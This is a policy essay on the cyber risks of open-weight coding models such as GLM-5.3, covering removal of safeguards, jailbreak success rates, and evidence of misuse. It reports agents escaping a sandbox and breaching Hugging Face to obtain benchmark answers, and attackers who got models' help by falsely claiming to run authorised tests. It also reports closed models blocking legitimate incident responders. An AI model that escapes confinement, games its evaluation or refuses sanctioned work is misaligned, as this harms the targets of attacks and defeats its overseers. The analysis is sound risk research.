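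### What comes with the download

Developers can apply four kinds of safeguards. They can leave hazardous material out of the training data, and they can train the model to refuse harmful requests. On their own service, they can screen requests, monitor long agent runs and suspend accounts. They can also set terms of access, such as identity checks for customers or conditions in a licence.

| Where the safeguard sits | Example | Does a downloader get it? | How it can fail |
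|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No texts on making pathogens more dangerous | Yes | Someone supplies the missing knowledge |
| Trained weights | Refusal of harmful requests | Yes | Someone misleads the model or alters the weights |
| Service around the model | Filters, monitoring, account suspensions | No | Someone runs the model elsewhere |
| Terms of access | Identity checks, licence conditions | Only the licence | Someone ignores the licence |

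A company that runs a downloaded model on its bug reports every night can replace much of the protection that stays with the developer by putting a filter in front of the model, logging every command and limiting what the agent can reach. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* notes that companies have more of this work to do when they run a model themselves. Irregular, the security company that tested GLM-5.3 in simulated networks, advises operators to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and to test how reliably it follows restrictions before giving it more access, as Pogorelec reports. These measures protect the company from dishonest employees and planted instructions, but a downloader who wants to attack other people can leave them out.

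Offering a model as a service also lets the developer correct mistakes after release. If Anthropic learns of a new way around Claude's safeguards, it can update its filters for every customer at once. Z.ai can publish improved weights for GLM-5.3, but copies that people have already downloaded stay as they are.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests in chat but did not refuse any exploit-development tasks. The most effective public jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed, so a chat request that got past the refusals might still produce little of use.

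GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. As in its hijacking tests, only the American models had their developers' filters switched on, so the comparison doesn't show how much better those models' training is.

CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried to get around the model's refusals only by prompting. Someone who hosts the model can also alter the weights, which CAISI did not test.

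GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on a TechCrunch report. This result is starker than CAISI's, but the wording of the requests may explain the difference. CAISI's chat requests stated a malicious purpose, while dual-use tasks may not, since they also have legitimate uses.

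### How GLM-5.3's refusals held up

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. None of the attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

The range covers three conditions, as ITmedia explains. Two techniques left the weights unchanged, and the model took part in harmful work in 64 percent of tests with one and 92 percent with the other. The 100 percent figure is for a version whose weights Anthropic had altered to weaken refusals, so it does not mean that every attempt on the released model succeeds. Even at 64 percent, though, an attacker would seldom need more than a few tries.

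No outsider can do the same to Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Claude's clean result therefore reflects its training, filters and closed weights together, and doesn't show how well its trained refusals would hold if the weights leaked.

Anthropic also measured refusals on standard sets of harmful requests. Tom's Hardware reports that the released GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, but its refusal rate fell to 6 percent after the alteration. The rate for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was 14 percent after the same change. ITmedia reports that the altered GLM-5.3 refused roughly 3, 2 and 12 percent of requests on three benchmarks, an average of about 6 percent. These benchmarks cover many kinds of harmful request, so they don't specifically measure help with cyberattacks. The unaltered model refused nothing in Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

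ITmedia reports that GLM-5.3 did equally well on a test of scientific ability before and after the change that removed its refusals, and that its cyber scores fell by only a few percent on some tests. Someone can evidently stop this model from refusing requests and keep most of its ability to carry them out. This makes the altered model more of a concern than it would be if the change had also damaged its abilities.

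Press accounts differ on what the alteration cost. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives about $1,200. Tom's Hardware gives $4,400 for GLM-5.3-Flash, and ITmedia gives the same sum for the full-size GLM-5.3. Either sum is very small next to the cost of training such a model, and only one person has to pay it, because anyone can copy the altered weights. According to Tom's Hardware, altered versions of open models are already common on Hugging Face, and people use many of them for security testing.

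Tom's Hardware argues that hardware is the larger obstacle. It estimates that generating 100 million tokens with the full-size model on eight rented Nvidia H200 chips would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That assumes the chips together produce only 100 tokens a second. Such servers usually handle many requests at once, which lowers the cost per token considerably. The expense may deter a lone amateur, but no one can maintain it as a safeguard, and it shrinks as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

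### Filtering the training data

A refusal withholds knowledge that is still in the weights. If a developer removes hazardous texts from the data before training, the model never learns what they contain, so nobody can recover that knowledge by weakening refusals.

The best-known evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining.

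The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in their prompt, for example from a search tool. They were also far smaller than GLM-5.3, and a larger model might infer more of the missing material from related knowledge. The result therefore supports filtering as a way to make misuse harder in biology, but it doesn't show that a filtered model would stay harmless if a well-equipped group gave it the right documents.

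*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) tests which pretraining safety measures, including filtering, still work after someone weakens a model's refusals. It sends 100 prompts, a balanced mix of harmful and harmless ones, to each of 20 systems, including original and altered models. Several judges label each answer as a refusal or not, and the researchers check the judges against a small set of human labels. If half the prompts are harmful, the standard error of the refusal rate on them can reach √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the test can detect only large differences. Refusals are also an indirect measure of filtering. A model that never learned something dangerous might agree to help and then give a useless answer, which this test would count as a failure to refuse.

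### Why code is harder to filter than biology

Dangerous biological knowledge is concentrated in fairly few specialised texts. Most users never need it, and a filter can find much of it by subject. When OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, it filtered the pretraining data to remove hazardous material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody has an equally clear list of cybersecurity material to leave out.

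Suppose a pull request adds one line that checks the length of an incoming message before the program copies it into memory. The change teaches a model to write safer code, but it also reveals that older versions accept messages of any length, which is the kind of mistake attackers look for. Because both lessons are in the same line, a training-data filter can't remove the dangerous one and keep the useful one. Many such fixes don't mention security, so a filter that searched for the subject would miss them. A filter strict enough to remove them all would leave a model that writes insecure code and can't repair it.

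A model can also learn to attack software from general training in coding, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview did. A coding agent can run a program, see how it fails and try again, so it can learn by experiment much of what was filtered out of its training data. A model with a gap in its knowledge of biology would need a laboratory to do the same. Coding agents also often have internet access, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can use what they look up.

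Developers could still remove collections of working attack code from training data, although these are public and an agent could find them again. Omitting deliberate practice in finding and exploiting flaws might be more promising. If such practice explains GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 in building exploits, a developer could skip it and keep most of a model's coding ability, though the two models differ in many other ways. Skipping it would also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to find the same flaws to repair them.

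### Training weights to resist changes

Another proposal is to publish weights that are hard to retrain for harmful purposes. The developer makes a copy of the model, attacks it by retraining it on hazardous tasks, and measures how well the attacked copy does on them. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats this with many attacks. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

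L(θ) + λ · Eₐ[H(a(θ))]

Here L(θ) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, a(θ) is the model after attack a, and H is the attacked model's skill at hazardous tasks. Eₐ is the average over the attacks the developer simulates, and λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that safeguards built this way could withstand hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, Qi and colleagues retested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes in how they ran the attacks often defeated the protection. They warned that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

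The formula helps explain the weakness. Training lowers the average success of the attacks the developer simulated, but an attacker will look for the one that works best, including attacks the developer never considered, and can try as many as he likes on his own machine. A reported number of steps therefore measures resistance only to the particular attacks tested, and someone with more computing power or a better idea may need much less effort.

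For coding models, tamper resistance also conflicts with a main reason for publishing weights, which is to let others train them further. The specialised SERA models learned from agent runs on one project, and a company might want to train GLM-5.3 on its own code in the same way, perhaps including its security fixes. The developer would need weights that can be trained this way but resist training for attacks. The two kinds of data overlap as much here as in pretraining, so weights that resisted one might well resist the other. Tamper resistance looks more feasible for biology, where the unwanted training data is easier to tell apart from the data customers use.

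### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks. It said it was staging the release because the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks", according to a news report on traeai. Selected security partners worked with the model in controlled settings while Z.ai ran security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety in public as its reason for delaying open weights.

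Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also promised to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Only the trained refusals are in the weights, and the other protections need somebody to operate them.

Trusted access is the hardest of these promises to reconcile with an open release. Z.ai can control who uses a function on its own service, but to withhold it from people who download the model, it would have to publish weights that lack the underlying skill. Irregular tested the officially released weights, so its results show that the public version has a great deal of attack skill, whatever Z.ai reserved for verified users.

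The licence for the full-size model includes a security review for very large companies, which are comparatively easy to identify and hold responsible. This condition can influence a company with lawyers, customers and a reputation to protect, but it does little to restrain a criminal group, which won't tell Z.ai that it is using the model. GLM-5.3 Flash, which built the $20.40 Chrome exploit with a researcher's help, has an MIT licence with no such review.

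OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their most cyber-capable models to registered organisations, but they don't plan to release the weights publicly later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts their lasting controls with Z.ai's temporary ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off a customer who abuses a model, but Z.ai can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### What a delay can achieve

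Two weeks of restricted access give defenders time to use a model before attackers have it. Fasano and colleagues report that the limited release of Mythos Preview allowed selected organisations to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These probably included some of the flaws that GLM-5.3 could have found, so some of the work for GLM-5.3's partners was already done.

After a flaw is found, maintainers still have to fix it and users have to install the fix. Suppose one of Z.ai's partners finds a flaw on day 3 and the software's maintainers publish a fix on day 10. When the weights come out on day 14, users have had four days to install it. Those who haven't are exposed to attackers who use GLM-5.3 to turn the published fix into an exploit. Two weeks can be enough to repair an online service that one company controls, but it is too short for software that millions of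 people update themselves or equipment that owners rarely update.

Findings since the release also suggest that a longer period before it would have been useful. According to Kumari, Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. Epoch AI used it to attack Firefox until Mozilla fixed an unpublished flaw in late October. Earlier testing might have caught some of these flaws before the weights were public. It could not have caught them all, and each extra month would have delayed access for the smaller security teams that Z.ai says it wants to help.

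Developers can also use a delay to improve the safeguards in the weights, but the evidence that this worked for GLM-5.3 is weak. Z.ai planned to do this, yet a month after the release Anthropic could still bypass the model's refusals in most of its tests. The two-week delay may still have made the model harder to misuse, but nobody has published a comparison of the weights before and after it.

The most valuable use of a delay is to decide whether to publish at all. To decide that, a developer has to test the model with the kinds of changes an attacker could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Before publishing the model, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of the company's closed model o3. If the result had been bad,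 OpenAI could have kept the weights private. Z.ai named an approximate release date on the day it announced GLM-5.3, which made it more awkward to stop if the assessments went badly. DeepSeek later decided to set safety conditions for publishing its most capable weights. This leaves more room to withhold a model, provided that the conditions cover altered versions and that DeepSeek is willing to find that a model fails them.

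## Whether open release adds to harm

Criminals may use a downloaded model in attacks that they would otherwise have carried out with some other tool. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other available means:

M = H(release) − H(no release)

Each H is the expected harm over the same period, after subtracting the attacks that defenders prevent. Suppose criminals would break into 1,000 companies a year without the release. After it, they use the new model in 400 break-ins, but 250 of these would have happened anyway. Defenders use the same model to prevent 100 others. The release has then added 50 break-ins, while a simple count of misuse would give 400. If defenders had prevented 200, M would be negative.

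Whether an open release adds to harm depends on what would have happened without it. If people compare each model only with the previous open one, every increase can look small while the total grows. Ten releases that each raise harm by 5 percent together raise it by 63 percent. Another developer might publish a similar model a few months later, so withholding one may only delay the harm. Defenders can use that delay, much as they now use the lag between closed and open models, which UK AISI estimates at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

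The argument that open-weight coding agents add serious harm has five premises:

1. Open models can do serious attack work.
2. People can remove the models' safeguards.
3. Attackers lack an equally good alternative.
4. Finding exploits was a real bottleneck for attackers.
5. Defenders do not gain as much as attackers do.

### Capability and safeguards

GLM-5.3 builds browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, which is strong evidence that open models can now do serious attack work. Objections to this claim have quickly become outdated. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about two months later.

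A more durable objection is that attackers lack the skill to use the models well. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said in June that many of the AI-written exploits and malware in real attacks weren't very good, and that attackers' skill in using models lagged behind their ambitions (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). Ready-made attack harnesses have since made up for some of this lack of skill.

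Removing a downloaded model's refusals takes few resources, and the altered models are easy to find. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the usual name for models altered in this way. People can also get around the safeguards of closed models. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix these weaknesses after release.

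### What attackers can use instead

A case from June 2026 suggests that attackers don't need open models. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how a friend of the researchers discovered that someone had taken over a server and was using it to attack others. The friend copied the attacker's working directory, including his prompt history, before cleaning the machine.

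The attacker was an amateur who worked mostly through Anthropic's Claude. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he gave vague orders such as "recon this", and the agent found weak services, wrote and ran exploits for them, and copied out data and passwords. He reached data from at least 14 companies but failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* adds that he asked the same agent to edit his CV, which revealed his name.

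When Claude hesitated, the user usually claimed to be doing authorised security testing, and this nearly always worked. The one exception was an attempt to steal from the accounts of a private individual and their family, which Claude refused because authorised tests don't target specific people.

He used a Claude Opus model, which was not Anthropic's most capable. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 would probably have added little to what he could already do. He had several copies of Claude taken from other people's machines, but Anthropic could have cut off any account it caught him using. A downloaded model with its refusals removed would have avoided that risk, but he would have needed expensive hardware or a hosting company that ignored what he was doing.

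Other attackers also go to some trouble to get hosted models. From October to early November 2026, Amazon's cloud division AWS observed campaigns that used ARTEX, an open-source attack harness. In the most significant one, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, attackers stole login details for AI services and used them to search for more. Free weights evidently don't meet every attacker's needs, perhaps because a large model is expensive to run. Some of the stolen access may have been to hosted open models, so the finding doesn't show that attackers prefer closed ones.

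Open release probably adds least to the harm done by an amateur who can mislead a closed model into helping. It adds more to the harm done by a well-equipped group that wants to hide its work or can't risk losing access to the model halfway through an attack.

### Whether exploits were the bottleneck

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic argue that building the exploit used to be the hardest step in attacking recently fixed flaws, because few people had the expertise. Their tests suggest this has changed. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and another eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. The exploits cost about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

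People can also do this without Anthropic's restricted model. The security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn published fixes for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. This used to take experienced specialists days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox showed that an open model, GLM-5.3, was capable enough. It built a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it, without a further click.

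Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding the exploit is only one step. A criminal would still have to put the page online, get people with the right version of Firefox to visit it, and avoid detection, then find files worth stealing on each computer and turn them into money. Much of this would have to happen before an update reached the victims. Epoch recommends that developers deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and avoid fixing flaws together if an attacker could combine them (*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*).

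Many real attacks don't need a new exploit. Microsoft attributes one large ARTEX campaign to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Over five days in October, the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times, or about 460 times per account (The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*). Most of its targeting failed, but it gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, in several cases within three hours.

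Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports another case, in which an agent searched GitHub for exposed keys and five minutes later was taking data from the cloud storage where a company kept its passwords and keys. Microsoft says ARTEX uses existing tools and introduces no new techniques.

The premise is therefore right about recently fixed flaws but too narrow for cybercrime as a whole. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but private agents could transform it by helping with many tasks. The argument for concern would be stronger if its fourth premise were about skilled labour in general.

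### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an open model helped a company investigate an attack by closed models. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, undisclosed model on ExploitGym, the benchmark for building exploits. It had switched off their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment that could reach the internet only through a server for installing software packages. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* describes what happened next, drawing on a post-mortem by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance.

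The agents found an unknown flaw in the package server and used it to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and attacked it. They combined flaws in the system that processes datasets to run their own commands on it, collected login details for the company's cloud servers, and moved from one internal system to another. No person directed them. The intrusion lasted about four days, with two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a day of intense activity. The agents obtained parts of three sets of solutions from a private repository, but these belonged to a different benchmark, CyberGym.

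The post-mortem lists several signs that the intruder was an autonomous agent. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilful moves with pointless commands, produced thousands of lines of made-up log text and left encryption keys where others could find them.

Hugging Face detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it. Its staff then tried to use leading closed models to reconstruct the attack, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. CBS News reports that Claude Opus and Fable blocked attempts to work out what the intruders' code did. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, using it to process more than 17,000 log events and establish the timeline, the traces the attack had left, the login details the agents had touched and the extent of the damage.

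The contrast with the OALABS case is awkward for developers of closed models. Claude helped an attacker who lied about his purpose, while safeguards on the same family of models blocked responders doing legitimate work.

The breach is good evidence that defenders can benefit from open models, but the responders used GLM-5.2 to read logs. It was good enough for that task, although it is much weaker than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. The case therefore supports releasing capable general models more than releasing those with the strongest attack skills.

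A closed model with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders might also have worked. Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's Trusted Access programme as part of a settlement between the two companies. But a company has to join such a programme before an emergency, and it may not want to send logs full of passwords to anyone else.

### How much defenders gain

Defenders can use models to find flaws before attackers do, but someone still has to fix the flaws. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97, or 6 percent, according to the Atlantic Council. Some of the reports were probably too recent for a fix. Still, faster reporting doesn't help much if volunteer maintainers can't keep up.

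Z.ai's own figures illustrate the timing problem. The company says it and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was still notifying the affected projects about others (My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*). About two weeks later, anyone could download the model and look for the same flaws. Different people with similar tools often find the same flaws. When Anand reported a serious one in an online shop, he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

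Defenders also have advantages. A single fix protects everyone who installs it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, but SaferAI's Papadatos calls this overstated, The Next Web reports. Attack agents are also easy to notice at present. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says they "trade stealth for speed", producing heavy traffic and interacting with almost everything they find, though later harnesses may be quieter. Decoys such as fake passwords and servers work well against these agents, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*.

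Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers depends mainly on how quickly an organisation can install fixes. A cloud company that updates its own servers within hours may gain more from GLM-5.3 than its attackers do. A hospital with old equipment probably loses, because attackers can act before it can install the fixes. Defenders already use closed models for much of this work, so open release mainly helps those who can't get access to closed models or can't share their data.

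### Observed misuse

Public reports from 2025 contain little evidence of attackers using open-weight coding models. That year, Anthropic described an extortion campaign and an espionage campaign in which agents did much of the work, but the attackers in both used Claude, whose weights are not public. In TechRadar's *Vulnerability exploitation*, a director at the security company Radware predicted that criminals would adapt open models and run them locally, but he cited no example of such an attack.

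Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns ARTEX, which a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published in July. Microsoft has seen at least six state-backed or criminal groups use it, and the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants by late November (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*). ARTEX is an open-source harness, not a model. Its operator can connect it to a closed model, an open one, or an open one without refusals, so an attack with ARTEX isn't necessarily an attack with an open model.

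The table lists criminal and state attacks from 2026, leaving out demonstrations by researchers.

| Targets | What happened | AI models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 14 companies | An amateur used agents to break in and steal data | Claude and OpenAI's Codex (closed) | BGR |
| Financial institutions in South Korea | Attackers used ARTEX | Claude (closed) | Kiến Thức |
| 400 financial institutions in Latin America | Attackers automated most of the work | Models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company | Mother Jones |
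| Hundreds of organisations worldwide | Storm-0940 used ARTEX | None | The Vanguard USA |
| Financial institutions, mostly in South-East Asia | The criminal group Storm-3358 used ARTEX | None | Kiến Thức |

Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* attributes the South Korean finding to CrowdStrike. The Latin American case comes from a report by The Information, which Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) summarises. This is the only case in the table that names a developer of open-weight models, Moonshot, but the attackers may have used Moonshot's hosted service. They reportedly got around some safeguards by convincing the models that they were in a harmless test environment.

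Criminals have shown interest in these models. In June, Baker told Axios that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Some claimed they only had to say they wanted to protect their company from password guessing. The posts show intent, but not how many of the users went on to attack anyone.

The tests by Epoch, Anthropic and Irregular, in contrast, show what open models can do under controlled conditions. The security company Mindgard also spent a week getting around the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Nobody was harmed in any of these tests, so they are evidence of potential misuse rather than actual attacks.

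### Why private use goes undercounted

A company that hosts a closed model can see its customers' requests, investigate suspicious ones and publish what it finds. When an attacker runs a downloaded model on his own machines, no one else sees the requests. Researchers at Cisco Talos study the prompt logs that agents using cloud-based models leave on computers, and OALABS relied on files from a hijacked server. An attacker who keeps both the model and the harness on his own hardware doesn't leave these records for others to find.

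Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. Investigators identify the model in 30 of the closed-model attacks but in only three of the open-model attacks. Closed models would then appear in ten times as many public reports, even though criminals used both equally often.

AWS partly got around this by setting up decoys that looked like servers offering access to language models. ARTEX agents sent the decoys requests that revealed details of their campaigns. But this method can't detect an agent that uses only a model on its operator's own network.

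In early November, a scan by the company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX servers exposed to the internet. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers, and such a scan can find the harness without showing which model it uses.

The undercount mainly affects estimates of which models attackers use. Victims can still notice a break-in whichever model the attacker used, so an increase in attacks could be noticeable even if nobody could attribute it to open models.

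### The disclosures of October 2026

So many serious flaws became public in October 2026 that some security experts called the month Black October. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that Google's threat researchers found the monthly number of disclosed flaws had doubled during the year because of AI. The two most prominent flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites whose server language is known, and could let an attacker take control of a web server.

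Public accounts trace the discovery of these PHP flaws to closed models. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the company Calif used OpenAI's models and that Wiz, Google's security company, used in-house ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Hackening* identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's largest software update ever fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Claude's help. So far, none of these accounts has traced any of the disclosures to an open-weight model.

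Attackers may still have used open models to exploit the flaws. Amazon reports attacks on PHP as early as 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, but there is no public evidence of which models the attackers used. Once the details were public, open models could have helped many others build exploits. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, later detected millions of attempts. But Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a rise in disclosures doesn't prove an equal rise in successful attacks.

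The October wave is good evidence that AI makes flaws easier to find, but weak evidence about how much risk open release adds, because as far as anyone has shown, most of the wave would have happened without open models.

### Explaining an attack and carrying it out

Training a model for agents also affects the risk, whether or not its weights are public. Suppose one model can explain how to break into a company's cloud account, and another can carry out the break-in itself. An attacker using the first has to write and run the commands, interpret errors and decide what to try next. If an intrusion takes 60 such steps at five minutes each, he spends five hours on it. With the second model, he might spend 15 minutes setting the goal and checking the result, so he could attack 20 companies in the same five hours.

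ARTEX works much like this. The operator specifies a target, and one agent divides the job into goals that the system can check. A planning agent chooses an action, and worker agents carry it out with ordinary hacking tools and record what they find. The planner uses these records to choose the next action, until the system reaches its goal or a limit. In an attack on the security company Barracuda, the system started with an unused cloud key and compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it.

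A harness can't do this with a model that loses track of its goal or gets tool calls wrong. Agent training teaches the model to work reliably over many steps, and the harness then directs its search. Dennison says that in Semgrep's tests of flaw detection, adding a good harness made a bigger difference than switching models. Publishing a better attack harness can therefore raise the risk from every model that works with it, including closed ones.

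Openness and agent training also reinforce each other. A long run on a hosted model gives the provider many chances to notice misuse. If its filters catch each harmful request with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a run of n requests goes unnoticed is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a provider has a 1 percent chance of noticing each request, a single question has a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed, but a run of 130 requests has only a 27 percent chance. The provider cannot notice either when the model runs on private hardware. Open release therefore removes more protection against the misuse of agents than against the misuse of models that only answer questions.

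The calculation overstates the protection that hosting gives, because a filter that misses one disguised request will probably miss similar ones. ARTEX can also switch between providers and accounts when it reaches a usage limit, so one provider may see only part of an attack.

### The public dispute

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter in July 2026 asking American policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The letter acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models help people find and repair flaws and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Nvidia cited the Hugging Face breach in support of these arguments when it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that promotes open tools for defenders.

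Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that his company had never called for a ban. But he denied that open access necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely where attackers have a strong advantage, and he wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question.

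The two sides disagree more about what to assume when the evidence is incomplete than about bans. Both also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips used to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei's proposal has the advantage that it could treat models differently. For example, a test might clear GLM-5.2 for reading logs and show that GLM-5.3 is too dangerous to publish. But such a test would need to measure the benefits to defenders as well as the attacks a model can carry out.

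A third position, from a Lawfare columnist, is that trying to keep such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on strengthening their defences. That may be right in the long run, but delaying their access by several months could still help organisations that are fixing their systems.

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April as an open-weight model. He expected more cyber incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He noted that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after its release.

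In his review on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might understate the disruption and that some AI safety researchers had been right to expect a new period of instability. He still thought others had exaggerated, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster".

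Two months was a short time to test Lambert's forecast, and attacks with ARTEX were increasing. Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, just after his review. The lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 also supports his forecast only weakly, because private use is hard to detect. The lack of any reported general collapse of public infrastructure supports it more strongly, because people would have noticed a collapse whichever model had caused it.

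## Who can oversee an agent that runs on private hardware

On private hardware, an honest company's use of a downloaded model is as hidden as an attacker's, so outsiders may never learn of mistakes the company's agent makes. Oversight means that someone other than the agent can see what it does, stop it, correct the model or withdraw it. Different people can hold these four powers, and publishing a model's weights changes who holds each one.

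Seeing what an agent does requires a record of its tool calls and their results. Stopping it means ending a run or blocking an action before it takes effect. Correcting it means changing the model, or the filters around it, so that later runs go better. Withdrawing the model means making it unavailable to one user or to everyone. A person or organization with one of these powers may lack the others. For instance, a site that distributes software packages can see that someone has downloaded a file but can't end the run of the agent that downloaded it.

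### One job in three arrangements

Suppose a company has an agent update the outside software packages that its private project depends on. Every night, the agent checks a package registry, a public site that distributes such packages, for newer versions. It installs them, runs the tests, fixes whatever broke and merges the change, all without human approval. One night, it installs a package that an attacker has tampered with. All the tests pass, even though the installation script has copied the company's cloud keys to the attacker's server.

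In the first arrangement, the agent uses Claude. The company's harness stores the full trajectory, and Anthropic also receives every request, including the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. Anthropic can block a request, suspend the account or change its filters. Anthropic would probably still miss this theft, because the script prints nothing about the keys, so no sign of them reaches the model.

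A closed developer is better placed to notice customers who misuse its model. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic also linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected attempts to train other models on Claude's answers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It banned tens of thousands of accounts in response (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). These are Anthropic's own figures, and the number of exchanges suggests that much of the activity took place before the bans.

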